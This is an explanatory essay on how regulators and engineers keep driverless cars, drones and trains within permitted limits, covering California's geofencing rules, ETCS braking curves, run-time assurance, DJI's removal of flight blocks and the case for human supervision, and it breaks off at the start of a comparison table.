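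The notice carries no fine of its own. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Rodriguez that a ticket for several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company". He saw some merit in the argument that keeping count of violations could be enough to change a company's behaviour, but thought the important question was what happens next. A notice can prompt the DMV to demand software versions, video and records of similar incidents, which would probably worry a company more than the fine for an illegal U-turn.

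### An emergency geofencing directive, step by step

Regulators cannot foresee every emergency, such as a gas leak, when they issue a permit, so California lets emergency officials temporarily close an area to driverless cars. This power originated in the California Legislature's bill *AB1777*. When an official closes an area, the permitted scope shrinks, and the company has to shrink its operating scope to match.

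Well before an emergency, a fire department tells the manufacturer that it wants to send geofencing messages. The manufacturer then has 30 business days to supply the information the department needs to send them.

Suppose a gas main then breaks at a San Francisco junction, and a fire captain asks a dispatcher to keep driverless cars away for two hours. Under the rules, dispatchers, first responders and police officers are all "emergency response officials", and the dispatcher can send the message by any common method of communication. The message can identify the place by an address, a junction or coordinates, but the definition does not require a radius. If the dispatcher names only the junction, the company has to decide how many surrounding streets to include.

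The company receives the message at 14:00. Its staff or software must turn the location into a boundary that the cars can use and send it to the fleet. Cars outside the boundary plan new routes, and cars inside it try to leave. If a fire engine is blocking a car, an official can reach the company's remote staff, who must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it or make it move as the official directs.

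Under the California DMV's deployment rules, the manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid" the area within two minutes of receiving the message. The testing rules have the same wording, and neither text sets a deadline for the last car to leave.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the message | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| Instructs its fleet | 14:01 | 14:03 |
| Last car leaves the area | 14:07 | 14:04 |
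| Two-minute duty | met | broken |

Company B cleared the street first but broke the rule. Company A kept to the limit, although one of its cars stayed near the leak for seven minutes.

People could easily read the limit differently. A summary in an early version of the bill would have had manufacturers direct a vehicle "to leave or avoid the area within 2 minutes", and the two minutes could apply to either the instruction or the departure. The DMV's announcement also states that any car already inside a restricted zone must exit, and that a violation may lead to restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances. Company A could therefore face action over its slow car, but not for breaking the two-minute limit.

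The DMV revised its definition of the closed area after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the statute. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, had asked the DMV to restore the statute's rule that emergency officials set how long a closure lasts and extend it where necessary. SFMTA explained that some emergencies close a road for days, while others allow traffic to resume before all the responders have left. The final rules leave the duration to the official.

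A deadline for clearing the area could cause a car to drive over a fire hose or through a line of people leaving a building. A duty to report how long each car took to leave would be a better addition. Officials could then tell a trapped car from one that was slow to respond.

The geofencing duty covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds. Remote staff responsible for a driverless heavy truck must follow first responders' directions when a detour is necessary, but the truck's manufacturer is not required to redirect its fleet within two minutes.

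### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates responsibility for how a vehicle drives from responsibility for running the service. The government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally in specified locations and circumstances. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the carmaker or software developer, is then responsible for the driving. If a trip has no responsible person in the vehicle, a licensed operator must oversee it.

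One company may hold both roles, but the Act still makes it easier to assign blame when a car goes out in the wrong weather, because the operator has duties of its own. Officials can fine a company, suspend or withdraw its authorisation, or order it to correct a fault or compensate those affected. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information about safety may be committing a crime, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured.

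The Act also creates permits for automated passenger services. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, so a British city can refuse it, whereas a Californian city is only notified by letter.

China combines permits for particular vehicles and places with a national technical standard. In December 2025 its industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 cars. One could drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on designated roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing. Cities have also run their own permit schemes for robotaxis.

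The mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 system whose user fails to take over must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The user cannot switch the system back on until the powertrain has restarted. A Level 4 system must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how serious the failure is.

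The standard sets the capabilities that every such vehicle must have, while a permit specifies where a particular vehicle may operate. A city cannot use the standard or UN Regulation No. 185 to determine whether a particular junction has room for another robotaxi fleet.

### Permission to fly

Drone rules go further than road rules because an authority may require permission for each flight. In the European Union, a riskier drone operation needs an operational authorisation from the national aviation authority. If the flight enters U-space, airspace that a member state has set aside for managed drone traffic, it also needs a flight authorisation.

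To get a flight authorisation, the drone operator sends the planned route and times to a certified U-space service provider. The provider checks the plan against airspace restrictions and other authorised flights. If it finds no conflicts, it authorises the plan and specifies how far the drone may deviate from the route. The operator then asks the provider to activate the authorisation just before take-off. Emergency flights and other special operations have priority, and the provider handles ordinary requests in the order they arrive.

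Air traffic control can temporarily change the limits of U-space in controlled airspace, for instance to let a rescue helicopter through. This resembles California's geofencing directive, except that the controller does not have to wait for each drone company to interpret a street address.

The United States has mostly allowed drone flights beyond the pilot's sight through individual waivers and exemptions. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed replacing much of this case-by-case approval with standard rules, Part 108. Under the proposal, a company would hold either a permit for lower-risk operations or a certificate for larger, riskier ones. A delivery company with a permit could have at most 100 active aircraft. The company would also ask the FAA to approve the area where it intends to fly, stating the area's boundaries and the approximate number of flights a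 day.

The proposal therefore ties permission to the scale of operations from the start. A delivery company that grew beyond the limits of its permit would have to obtain a certificate, whereas a Californian robotaxi company can enlarge its fleet without applying for an amendment.

### Permission to run on a railway

European railways separate permission for the vehicle from the check on its route. The European Union Agency for Railways or a national safety authority authorises a vehicle for an area of use, such as the German and Austrian networks. The authority must decide within four months of receiving all the relevant information.

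Before the railway company runs the train, it must check that the train is compatible with the route. The infrastructure manager supplies the data for this check free of charge. A train may be too heavy for a bridge, too wide for a tunnel or unable to work with the signalling. It may also fail to register on the equipment that detects trains, in which case the signalling could treat an occupied track as empty. A train with any of these problems is not necessarily defective and could run safely on another line in the same country.

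The railway company makes this last check itself, so even a strict system of public permission relies on the operator to check part of the boundary. The operator has less room for wishful thinking than a robotaxi developer defining "light rain", because it compares an axle load or a train's width with a published number.

Authorisation is harder for a driverless main-line train than for a conventional one. The EU's 2023 signalling specification supports automatic operation up to GoA2, in which a driver remains in the cab. A developer that wants to remove the driver has no common specification for detecting people on the track.

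| System | What needs permission | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | testing, deployment and listed changes | adopted 28 April 2026; notices and emergency geofencing duties from 1 July 2026 |
| Britain | vehicle, operator and passenger service | Act passed in May 2024; in June 2025 the government planned pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027 |
| China | vehicle type, with separate permits for places and services | GB 44721 published 30 July 2026; applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028 |
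| EU drones | operation and, in U-space, each flight | U-space rules have applied since January 2023, in airspace that a member state designates |
| US drones | operator and area under Part 108 | proposed in August 2025 |
| EU railways | vehicle and area of use, followed by the operator's route check | in force |

### The cost of waiting

If driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers, each month of delay leaves people exposed to the greater danger of human driving. Delay also costs companies money, and small ones may run out before a large rival does.

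California's ban on heavy driverless vehicles shows how long an authority can take to change its rules. The DMV opened its new rules for comment in April 2025, revised them twice and adopted them a year later. Until then, many Californian developers had to test their largest trucks in states such as Texas because California offered no clear route to a permit, according to the trade site Carrier Atlas. The ban protected Californians from early tests, but it also meant that the state's regulator did not supervise those tests.

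Reviewing applications also takes time. The DMV allows itself 30 business days to say whether a deployment application is incomplete, and another 30 after accepting it as complete to point out deficiencies, for a total of about 12 weeks. SFCTA calculates that a company with 100 cars could drive the required miles for both test stages in 40 days, so the review might take longer than the driving.

Reporting adds to the work. SVLG's *New Public Comment Letter on revised AV Rules*, from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, complained that the reporting requirements were extensive and gave companies too little time to build systems for them. It also objected that the DMV had not said how it would choose the outside reviewers of a safety case. The second objection is fair, because a company cannot prepare properly for a review without knowing what qualifications the reviewers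 must have.

The DMV made several concessions. It kept two-year testing permits, and it dropped a requirement for truck companies to submit every route after they argued that the list would be burdensome to maintain. It also stopped requiring a report each time a test driver switched off the automation, because many of those reports described routine precautions and contained little information about safety. Companies now report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably.

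Authorities can also speed up individual decisions by setting the criteria in advance. In U-space, for example, a certified provider can check a flight plan by computer without an official reading it. A robotaxi's request to enter a new neighbourhood is harder to automate, because no database records how local drivers behave at an awkward junction.

### Different rules on each side of a border

A truck can cross several American states in a day, and what it is permitted to do may change at every border. Carrier Atlas describes California's approach as more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states. The make and model of a heavy driverless truck entering California must be listed on an approved deployment permit, even if the truck has driven safely in Texas for years.

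Federal law also limits what a state may require, because it governs vehicle safety standards in the United States. Inside Global Tech notes that some of California's conditions may intrude on that federal authority, such as the two-way voice device for emergency officials and the cabin light that shows when the automation is on. If a court found that federal law overrode the voice device requirement, a fire captain could lose one way of talking to a company whose car was blocking the road.

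Some local variation is justified, since Phoenix has little need for a rule about ice and a narrow street in San Francisco may need limits that a Texas freeway does not. It makes less sense for each state to specify its own voice device or cabin light. Europe's railways divide these decisions reasonably, with one authorisation that can cover a vehicle across several countries and a separate check for each route. Under a similar division for road vehicles, a national authority would decide on the design and a local one would decide on streets, hours and fleet size.

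### Relying on the company's data

The hardest objection to answer is that an authority gets most of its information from the company. The company records the miles, describes the safety case and certifies that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the disclosed ODD. If the company is mistaken or dishonest, the permit may add little assurance beyond the company's own claims.

In October 2023, a robotaxi in California belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging and that it had learned of it from another government agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks after the crash.

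The DMV could act because it had a permit to suspend, but it had depended on another agency to find out what happened. Its 2026 rules are meant to reduce that dependence. Companies must submit regular data on miles, failures and stranded cars, and the DMV can demand records after a credible report from another agency or a member of the public. Applicants sign their plans and reports under penalty of perjury. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV cites these reports and its power to demand records as grounds for dropping the route lists, arguing that it can supervise a company after granting the permit as well as before.

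The rules require remote staff to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, objected that a company only has to certify in its application that it will meet this standard. The agency wanted monthly figures on how many calls connected within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes.

A city could collect some of those figures, because its dispatchers know when they called and when someone answered. The two-minute geofencing limit is harder to check, because dispatchers know when they sent the message but only the company's records show when the instruction reached the fleet. The DMV can demand those records after an incident, though it would first need a reason to suspect that the instruction was late.

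Britain's Act offers a stronger remedy by providing for inspectors who can investigate incidents and obtain evidence directly, to reduce future risk rather than assign blame. Engineers may speak more openly to such an inspector than to an official who is deciding whether to suspend their employer's permit. The inspectors would still need enough technical skill to notice an incomplete log, and regulators have to compete with the companies they supervise for people with that skill.

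## The case for a separate mechanism that enforces the boundary

Permits and inspections rely on people to keep a system within its limits. Many signalling engineers would add a component that does not need anyone's cooperation. It compares the vehicle's position and speed with the limit and applies the brakes if the vehicle is about to cross it, regardless of what the driving software commands.

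The argument starts from the fact that nobody can trace a neural network's decisions to written requirements, and testing cannot make up for this. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) gives the maximum failure rate that railways expect of the on-board part of the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises train speeds. It may fail to command the brakes when it should no more than once per billion hours on average. By the 3/m rule used earlier for heavy rain, a company would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to support that figure by testing alone, or some 340,000 years for a single train.

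Engineers can support such figures for conventional equipment with other evidence. ETCS is a sizeable program, but engineers can prove that each of its functions gives the right answer for every permitted input, and run it on duplicate computers that must agree. If a component of this kind can always overrule the neural network, the network cannot take the train past the limit, even if it is sophisticated and unproven.

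A separate enforcement unit only works if it does not fail together with the driving software. As an invented example, suppose the software tries to cross a boundary once in 1,000 hours, and the enforcement unit misses one attempt in 100,000. If the failures are independent, the vehicle crosses once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that 1% of the attempts are caused by errors in satellite positioning, and the enforcement unit misses all of these because it uses the same receiver. The vehicle then crosses about once in 100,000 hours, which is 1,000 times as often. This is why engineers care so much about separate sensors, power supplies and computers.

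### How ETCS stops a train

On a line where ETCS works by radio, the signalling equipment first locks a route and checks that no other train is on it. A control centre then sends the train a movement authority to the end of that route, along with the speed limits and slopes on the way. Transponders between the rails give the train fixed reference points. Between transponders, the train estimates its position from its own sensors, and the uncertainty grows until the train passes the next transponder. The on-board computer allows for this by treating the front of the train as further ahead than its best estimate.

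The computer then works backwards from the point where the train must stop. For each position on the approach, it calculates the highest speed from which the emergency brake could still stop the train in time. Plotted against distance, these speeds form a braking curve. Its shape depends on the deceleration that the computer can count on:

a_safe = a_nominal × K_dry × [K_wet + M × (1 − K_wet)] + a_slope

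Here a_nominal is the deceleration of a train with all its brakes working in reference conditions. K_dry reduces it to a value the train will reach on dry rails with a chosen level of confidence, and K_wet reduces it again for slippery rails. M ranges from 0, which applies the full wet-rail reduction, to 1, which applies none of it. The last term is negative when the track runs downhill.

For example, a train might have a nominal deceleration of 1.25 m/s², K_dry of 0.72, K_wet of 0.86 and M of 0, and be on a slope that falls 1 metre in 100. Multiplying the first three values gives about 0.77 m/s², and the slope reduces that by 0.1. The computer therefore uses a deceleration of just under 0.7 m/s², although the train can normally brake almost twice as hard.

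Under the division of roles described earlier, the company that runs the train supplies the nominal deceleration and the two K factors, and the infrastructure manager chooses M and the level of confidence. In the European Railway Agency's example of a conventional passenger train, the level of confidence is 99.999999%.

In that example the train is travelling downhill at 160 km/h towards a stopping point. If the driver did nothing, the following would happen.

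| Distance to the stopping point | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2,107 m | The cab display tells the driver to start braking |
| 1,707 m | The permitted speed starts to fall below the train's speed, and a warning follows |
| 1,529 m | The computer applies the emergency brake |

The driver has nine seconds between the first two points and four more before the computer takes over. Some older systems react only when a train passes a red signal, which the agency compares to a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

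The caution reduces capacity, because trains that must brake earlier have to run further apart. Less detailed data reduces it further. If the crew describes the same train by a single brake percentage instead of a stored braking profile, the first indication comes at 2,464 m. The Czech company AŽD argues in *ETCS Braking curves* that the computer should take more account of whether a train is already slowing down, which would move the limits closer to the stopping point. AŽD sells signalling equipment, but its complaint is reasonable, because a driver who is braking properly gains nothing from an intervention.

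Automatic train operation (ATO) software works under ETCS supervision. It accelerates, coasts and brakes in place of the driver to keep to the timetable, and is designed to stay below the ETCS limits. If a fault makes it command full power near the end of the movement authority, ETCS cuts the power and applies the brakes. A developer could replace the ATO software with a learned system and still rely on that protection, as long as the new software could not alter the ETCS data or block the brake command.

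ETCS stops a train at the end of its movement authority, but it cannot detect a fallen tree on the line before that point, so it cannot replace the driver who watches the track at GoA2.

### The intervention distance

A simpler formula gives the distance that any such mechanism has to calculate. If a vehicle is moving at speed v towards a fixed limit, and its brakes take full effect t seconds after the mechanism should act, the vehicle covers a distance of vt in that time.

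It then slows at a constant rate a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the vehicle covers another v²/(2a). If its measured position could be wrong by e, the mechanism must add that as well. It therefore has to intervene when the distance left falls to

d = vt + v²/(2a) + e.

The values below are illustrative.

| | Train | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, v | 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) | 15 m/s |
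| Delay, t | 5 s | 1 s |
| Deceleration, a | 0.7 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Position error, e | 0 | 5 m |
| Distance during the delay | 222 m | 15 m |
| Braking distance | 1,411 m | 37.5 m |
| Intervention distance, d | about 1,630 m | 57.5 m |

The result for the train is about 100 m longer than the emergency braking point in the European Railway Agency's example, mainly because the delay here is longer.

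Speed matters most because the formula squares it. At 30 m/s the same drone would need 185 m, more than three times as far. The formula can also be solved for the highest speed at which a vehicle may approach the boundary. At 30 m from the boundary, the drone has 25 m in which to stop after allowing for the position error, so it may fly no faster than about 9.6 m/s. This limit falls as the drone gets closer, and a drone that obeyed it would have its own braking curve.

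A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in flight, so it has to turn away from the boundary. If it flies straight at the boundary, its turning radius replaces the braking distance. The radius is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and φ is the angle of bank. At 25 m/s and 30 degrees, the drone needs about 110 m for the turn, plus the allowances for delay and position error. A boundary that suits a small helicopter-like drone may therefore be useless for a fixed-wing one unless the operator moves it inwards.

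### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation has a general standard for this arrangement, published by the standards organisation ASTM. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269, describes how to build an aircraft around a function, such as a neural network or an off-the-shelf program, that was not developed to traditional aerospace standards. A monitor tracks the aircraft and switches control to a trusted backup before the aircraft reaches an unsafe state. ASTM calls this run-time assurance.

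ASTM presents a separate enforcement mechanism as an alternative to proving the complex function safe at the design stage. According to the scope published in AI Standards Hub's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, the components that provide the assurance must meet the level of rigour required by a safety assessment. An applicant therefore has to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup instead of the neural network.

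The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well, with a simple one that engineers can verify. Let R be the set of situations from which the simple controller can still keep the vehicle within its limits. At each step, the decision logic does the following:

1. It measures the vehicle's present state, including position and speed.
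2. It calculates every state that the vehicle could reach before the next check, whatever the complex controller commands.
3. If all of those states lie inside R, the complex controller keeps control.
4. If any of them lies outside R, the simple controller takes over.

Switching when the vehicle reaches the boundary would be too late. In the example of the drone flying at 15 m/s, R excludes every position less than 57.5 m from the fence, although the drone is still legally inside it. If the monitor checks once a second instead of continuously, the drone can travel another 15 m between checks, so the decision logic has to act 15 m earlier.

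*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a presentation from the aircraft electronics company Collins Aerospace, claims that the architecture prevents any surprises left in a learned component from affecting the safety of the system. That is true only of hazards that the monitor covers. If a network steers a taxiing aircraft towards a parked truck and the monitor checks only the distance from the centreline, the aircraft can hit the truck without triggering a switch.

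### The F-16's automatic recovery

The best-known working example is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered US Air Force service in 2014 and protects pilots from flying into the ground. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre itself and then returns control to the pilot.

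In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft dived. His instructor, flying nearby, told him over the radio to recover. The pilot was unconscious and could not have acted on a warning either, but the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

The Air Force, which owns the system, and Lockheed Martin, which makes it, credit it with saving more than ten pilots. Neither is an independent source, and their figure does not show how many crashes the system failed to prevent. The individual cases are still strong evidence, because flight recordings show where each aircraft was heading when the system took over.

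The designers of a collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft ranked their goals as doing no harm, not impeding the pilot and avoiding collisions, in that order. They put collision avoidance last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that kept taking control during normal low passes. The designers therefore had the system wait until an alert pilot would already have acted.

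The system protects against human error, but its calculation does not depend on who or what is flying. It would work the same way if a neural network were flying the aircraft, with the same limits. For example, its predicted recovery would not account for a new radio mast that is missing from the terrain map.

### NASA's assured geofence

Ordinary drone geofences usually run inside the autopilot or the pilot's app, so the same software fault could send the drone off course and disable the fence. NASA's Langley Research Center tried to remove that weakness with Safeguard, a separate unit on the drone that tracks the aircraft's position relative to areas it must stay inside or avoid. When the drone nears a boundary, the unit first signals the autopilot to take evasive action. If that fails, the unit can cut power to the motors in time for the drone to come down on the permitted side.

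Cutting the power changes the distance calculation because a drone keeps moving forward as it falls. From 60 m up, a drone takes about 3.5 seconds to fall if air resistance is ignored. At 15 m/s, it travels about 52 m forward in that time. With the delay and position error from the earlier example, the unit has to act about 72 m from the boundary instead of 57.5 m. The operator must also be able to accept a crash in that area, which may be reasonable over a field but not over a school.

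### Safety envelopes on the road

Road engineers have proposed comparable rules for the space around a car. The most prominent is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. For a car following another in the same lane, its minimum distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½αρ² + (v_r + αρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max).

The rear car travels at v_r and may accelerate at up to α during its response time ρ. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car travels at v_f and brakes at no more than b_max. The formula takes the farthest the rear car could travel before stopping and subtracts the shortest distance in which the front car could stop.

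Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is about 40 m. If wet leaves reduce the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² while the front car keeps its grip, the safe distance rises to about 95 m. A car that kept 40 m away because its software assumed a dry road would have followed the rule and could still crash.

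The guarantee therefore holds only if the other driver brakes no harder than assumed, the tyres grip at least as well as assumed, and the car has measured the distance correctly. Even then, somebody else could still drive into the car.

Correct measurement is the hardest condition to meet. If the car's neural network fails to recognise a grey van blocking the lane, the van will be missing from the list of objects that the network supplies to the envelope. The envelope then calculates a safe distance to the next vehicle on the list and allows the car to accelerate. A separate radar might detect the van without recognising it, but a simple radar rule may also brake for a metal sign above the road. ETCS avoids this problem because the track equipment reports whether a section is occupied, so the train does not have to recognise what is on it.

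Other road limits are easier to enforce. A speed cap needs a speedometer, and a map-based block could have kept Waymo's cars off Californian freeways after the November 2026 order. The block would have to act at the entrance ramps, because satellite positioning alone could mistake a freeway for a local street a few metres away. It would not have kept cars out of the closed work zone on Route 101 unless somebody had first added the closure to the map.

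### The Cambrian line incident

Enforcement equipment that works properly will still enforce the wrong limits if it receives them, as happened on the Cambrian lines in Wales. On 20 October 2017 a driver there told the signaller that the speeds on his cab display did not reflect temporary speed restrictions, according to *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), an interim report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. Steve Hobson wrote in *Modern Railways* that the signallers had no indication of anything abnormal.

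The speed restrictions were meant to give people using level crossings enough time to cross after a train came into view. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) found that four trains ran without the restrictions that morning, and that one approached a crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt, but if the train had come into view 250 m away, a distance chosen here for illustration, a person would have had 11 seconds to cross instead of 30.

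The signalling computer had restarted automatically the previous evening without loading the restrictions. According to Network Rail's summary, a display screen wrongly showed them as loaded for transmission to the trains, so anyone who checked it would have been falsely reassured.

The train stayed within the movement authority and speed limits held by its onboard equipment, so the equipment did not command the brakes. The failure rate of one in a billion per hour covers only whether ETCS commands the brakes when the information it has received requires it. The system made the permissive assumption described earlier for design domains, treating the absence of a restriction as permission to run at the normal speed.

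The incident shows that the data needs its own protection, though it is hard to blame the idea of independent enforcement for what happened. A safer design would number each complete set of restrictions and have the train check the number before it accepts a movement authority. If the set were missing or out of date, the train would run at a low default speed. The signaller's screen would also have to base its confirmation on what the trains had received, not on what the computer was supposed to have sent.

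A driver caught the fault because he remembered what the limits should have been. A driverless train would have lacked that check, unless its designers had added a second source of restrictions to compare with the first.

Going back to unenforced limits would not have been safer. *Overspeeds in blanket speed restrictions, south Wales, 27 January 2025* (2025) describes trains exceeding speed restrictions that staff had to pass on by message. It calls for more reliable ways of getting those messages to drivers and signallers, including automatic radio broadcasts. One loading fault removed the enforced limits for four trains, but without enforcement every limit depends on a message reaching each driver and on the driver acting on it.

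### DJI replaces flight blocks with warnings

The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones. In 2013 it introduced a geofencing system that could prevent its drones from flying near airports, prisons and other sensitive places. On 13 January 2025 it removed these blocks for most of its drones in the United States. The former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", in which the app displays an alert and the pilot decides whether to continue. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier.

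One reason DJI gave was that aviation authorities hold the pilot responsible for a flight. In more than a decade, none of the regulators it mentions had made geofencing compulsory. They had chosen other tools, such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast its identity and position. DJI also said the old zones followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's maps. A pilot could get instant permission from the FAA to fly near an airport and still have to wait for a DJI employee to unlock the drone, which DJI said delayed police and rescue teams.

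The last complaint is serious. DJI's fence followed the company's own map rather than the legal boundary set by the FAA, so it could block a flight that the FAA had approved. A fence that accepted the FAA's electronic permissions would have solved that problem without removing the blocks. DJI's description of the system as an educational tool is less convincing, because the system also prevented drones from taking off.

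Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reported that DJI's former head of policy criticized the decision. In Commercial UAV News, a critic whose employer sells counter-drone equipment predicted more incidents and doubted that Remote ID could replace DJI's block. Remote ID can help the police find a pilot, but it does not stop the drone, and hobby drones under 250 grams do not have to broadcast it.

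Evidence from before the change suggests that blocks worked better than warnings. Over 19 days of monitoring in Tampa, Florida, detectors recorded about 260 flights by DJI drones and none inside a Restricted Zone. At least half of the pilots who received an enhanced warning acknowledged it and flew on. The sample was small and came from one city, and it does not show how many pilots would have entered the restricted areas without the block. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* describes research at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that similarly found that geofencing did little to deter pilots unless it restricted the flight.

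ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-sponsored study, predicted that removing the blocks would probably increase incursions. Its researchers had finished collecting data before the change, so they called the actual effect unknown. Their data also shows that the old system left many flights uncontrolled. Near the airport at Terre Haute, Indiana, they could match only 121 of 376 flights to an approval in the FAA's automated system, though some of the others may have had permission by other means.

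The later figures are worrying, but they do not settle the question.

| Figure | Why it does not show the effect of DJI's change |
|---|---|
| 601 drone sightings near US airports in April to June 2026, against 320 in the previous quarter | The blocks had been gone for over a year in both quarters, and more people fly drones in spring |
| 218 sightings over US wildfires in 2025, against 125 in total over seven years | 184 came from the Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles, which started before the change |
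| "No evidence of increased risk" in the EU after the 2024 change | The claim is DJI's own, and it published no figures with it |

The airport figures appear in Khan's opinion article *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?* (2026), in which Khan treats each sighting as a warning. Sightings are weak evidence, since pilots can mistake other objects for drones. In Khan's own example, a JetBlue crew reported a possible collision near New York in June 2026, but inspectors found no damage or other sign of one. ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026) also reported a rise in sightings in restricted airspace around the city.

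*Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026) gives the wildfire figures for the US Forest Service. In the best-known incident, a drone tore a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft near Malibu on 9 January 2025, four days before DJI lifted its blocks. Investigators then brought in drone-detection equipment, which could also have raised the count. Outside the two Los Angeles fires there were 34 sightings in 2025, compared with an average of about 18 a year in the earlier total. DJI's change could explain the increase, but so could more drones and better detection.

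A useful comparison would cover the same airports before and after January 2025, separate DJI drones from other makes, and adjust for the number of flights. Europe could provide a second test because DJI changed its system there country by country.

Without a mechanism that blocks prohibited flights, authorities have to rely on penalties afterward. FAA (2026) lists fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 drone operations. The largest was for flying near emergency aircraft at a wildfire in April 2023, and the FAA did not impose it until 2025. Such a fine may deter other pilots, but it comes too late to help the aircraft that had to stay on the ground.

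DJI's system also lacked the independence that supporters of a separate mechanism want. The company made the map, ran the geofence in its own software and removed it with an update. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reported that the FAA said it did not require geofencing, so DJI needed nobody's permission. An authority that wants to rely on a geofence for safety has to require one and control who may change it.

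### Which limits a simple mechanism can enforce

A limit suits this kind of enforcement if an ordinary instrument can measure how close the vehicle is to it and a known action can keep the vehicle within it. It also helps if two engineers with the same readings would always agree on whether the vehicle had crossed the limit.

| Limit | What the mechanism needs | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| End of a movement authority | position, speed, braking data | good, and in daily use |
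| Height or map boundary for a drone | position, height, speed | good where positioning is reliable |
| Maximum speed or permitted hours | speedometer, clock | good |
| Temporary closure | position and an up-to-date notice | good only if the notice arrives |
| Rainfall | a rain sensor with a known error | fair |
| Clear road or track ahead | recognition of people and objects | poor, except where track equipment can detect trains |
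| A police officer's directions | interpretation of gestures and context | poor |

Rain is a borderline case. The invented motorway car is limited to 40 km/h in rain above 4 mm per hour. A simple mechanism could allow for the sensor error of 1 mm per hour by enforcing that limit from a reading of 3 mm per hour. This would sometimes slow the car unnecessarily, but the mechanism would not need a neural network to decide whether the rain was heavy.

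For the last two rows, a developer may have to use a second learned system as the monitor, which brings back the verification problem that the separate mechanism was meant to avoid. Engineers can still reduce how much depends on recognition, as they do on driverless metros with fences and platform doors. On an ordinary street, the nearest equivalent is often a low speed cap. The car may still fail to detect a pedestrian, but slowing from 40 mph to 20 mph cuts its braking distance by three-quarters.

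## The case for a supervising human

A separate mechanism can hold a train to a stopping point, but it cannot interpret a police officer's gestures. Supporters of human supervision would let the software run in a wide range of conditions and make a person responsible for noticing when it should not be running. They argue that any list of conditions written in advance will leave out something that matters on the day. For example, an operational design domain (ODD) might allow a 30 mph street in dry daylight but not cover the case where a school fair has just ended and children are running between the parked cars. A driver who sees the children can slow down.

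Tesla made this argument to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, after a fatal crash in Florida in 2019. It said ODD limits did not apply to a Level 2 system such as its Autopilot, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it.

The case for a supervising human depends on how many of the software's mistakes that person catches. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours and an alert driver catches 99% of them, so the car crashes once in 10,000 hours. The software then becomes ten times better, but the driver relaxes and catches only 85% of its mistakes. Crashes become more frequent, at one in about 6,700 hours. If the software improved tenfold again, crashes would be no more frequent than at the start, even if the driver caught nothing. These figures are invented, but they show why a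 fairly good system can be more dangerous than a poor one. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, calls this the automation paradox in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

### Assistance on almost any road

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the best-known system that relies on a supervising driver almost everywhere. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible for the whole trip. The head of type approval at the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, said drivers could use it in all road conditions, including narrow streets and paths that cyclists use (Alvarez, 2026, *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*).

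Other companies restrict their systems to particular roads.

| System | Level | Where it works | Who watches the road |
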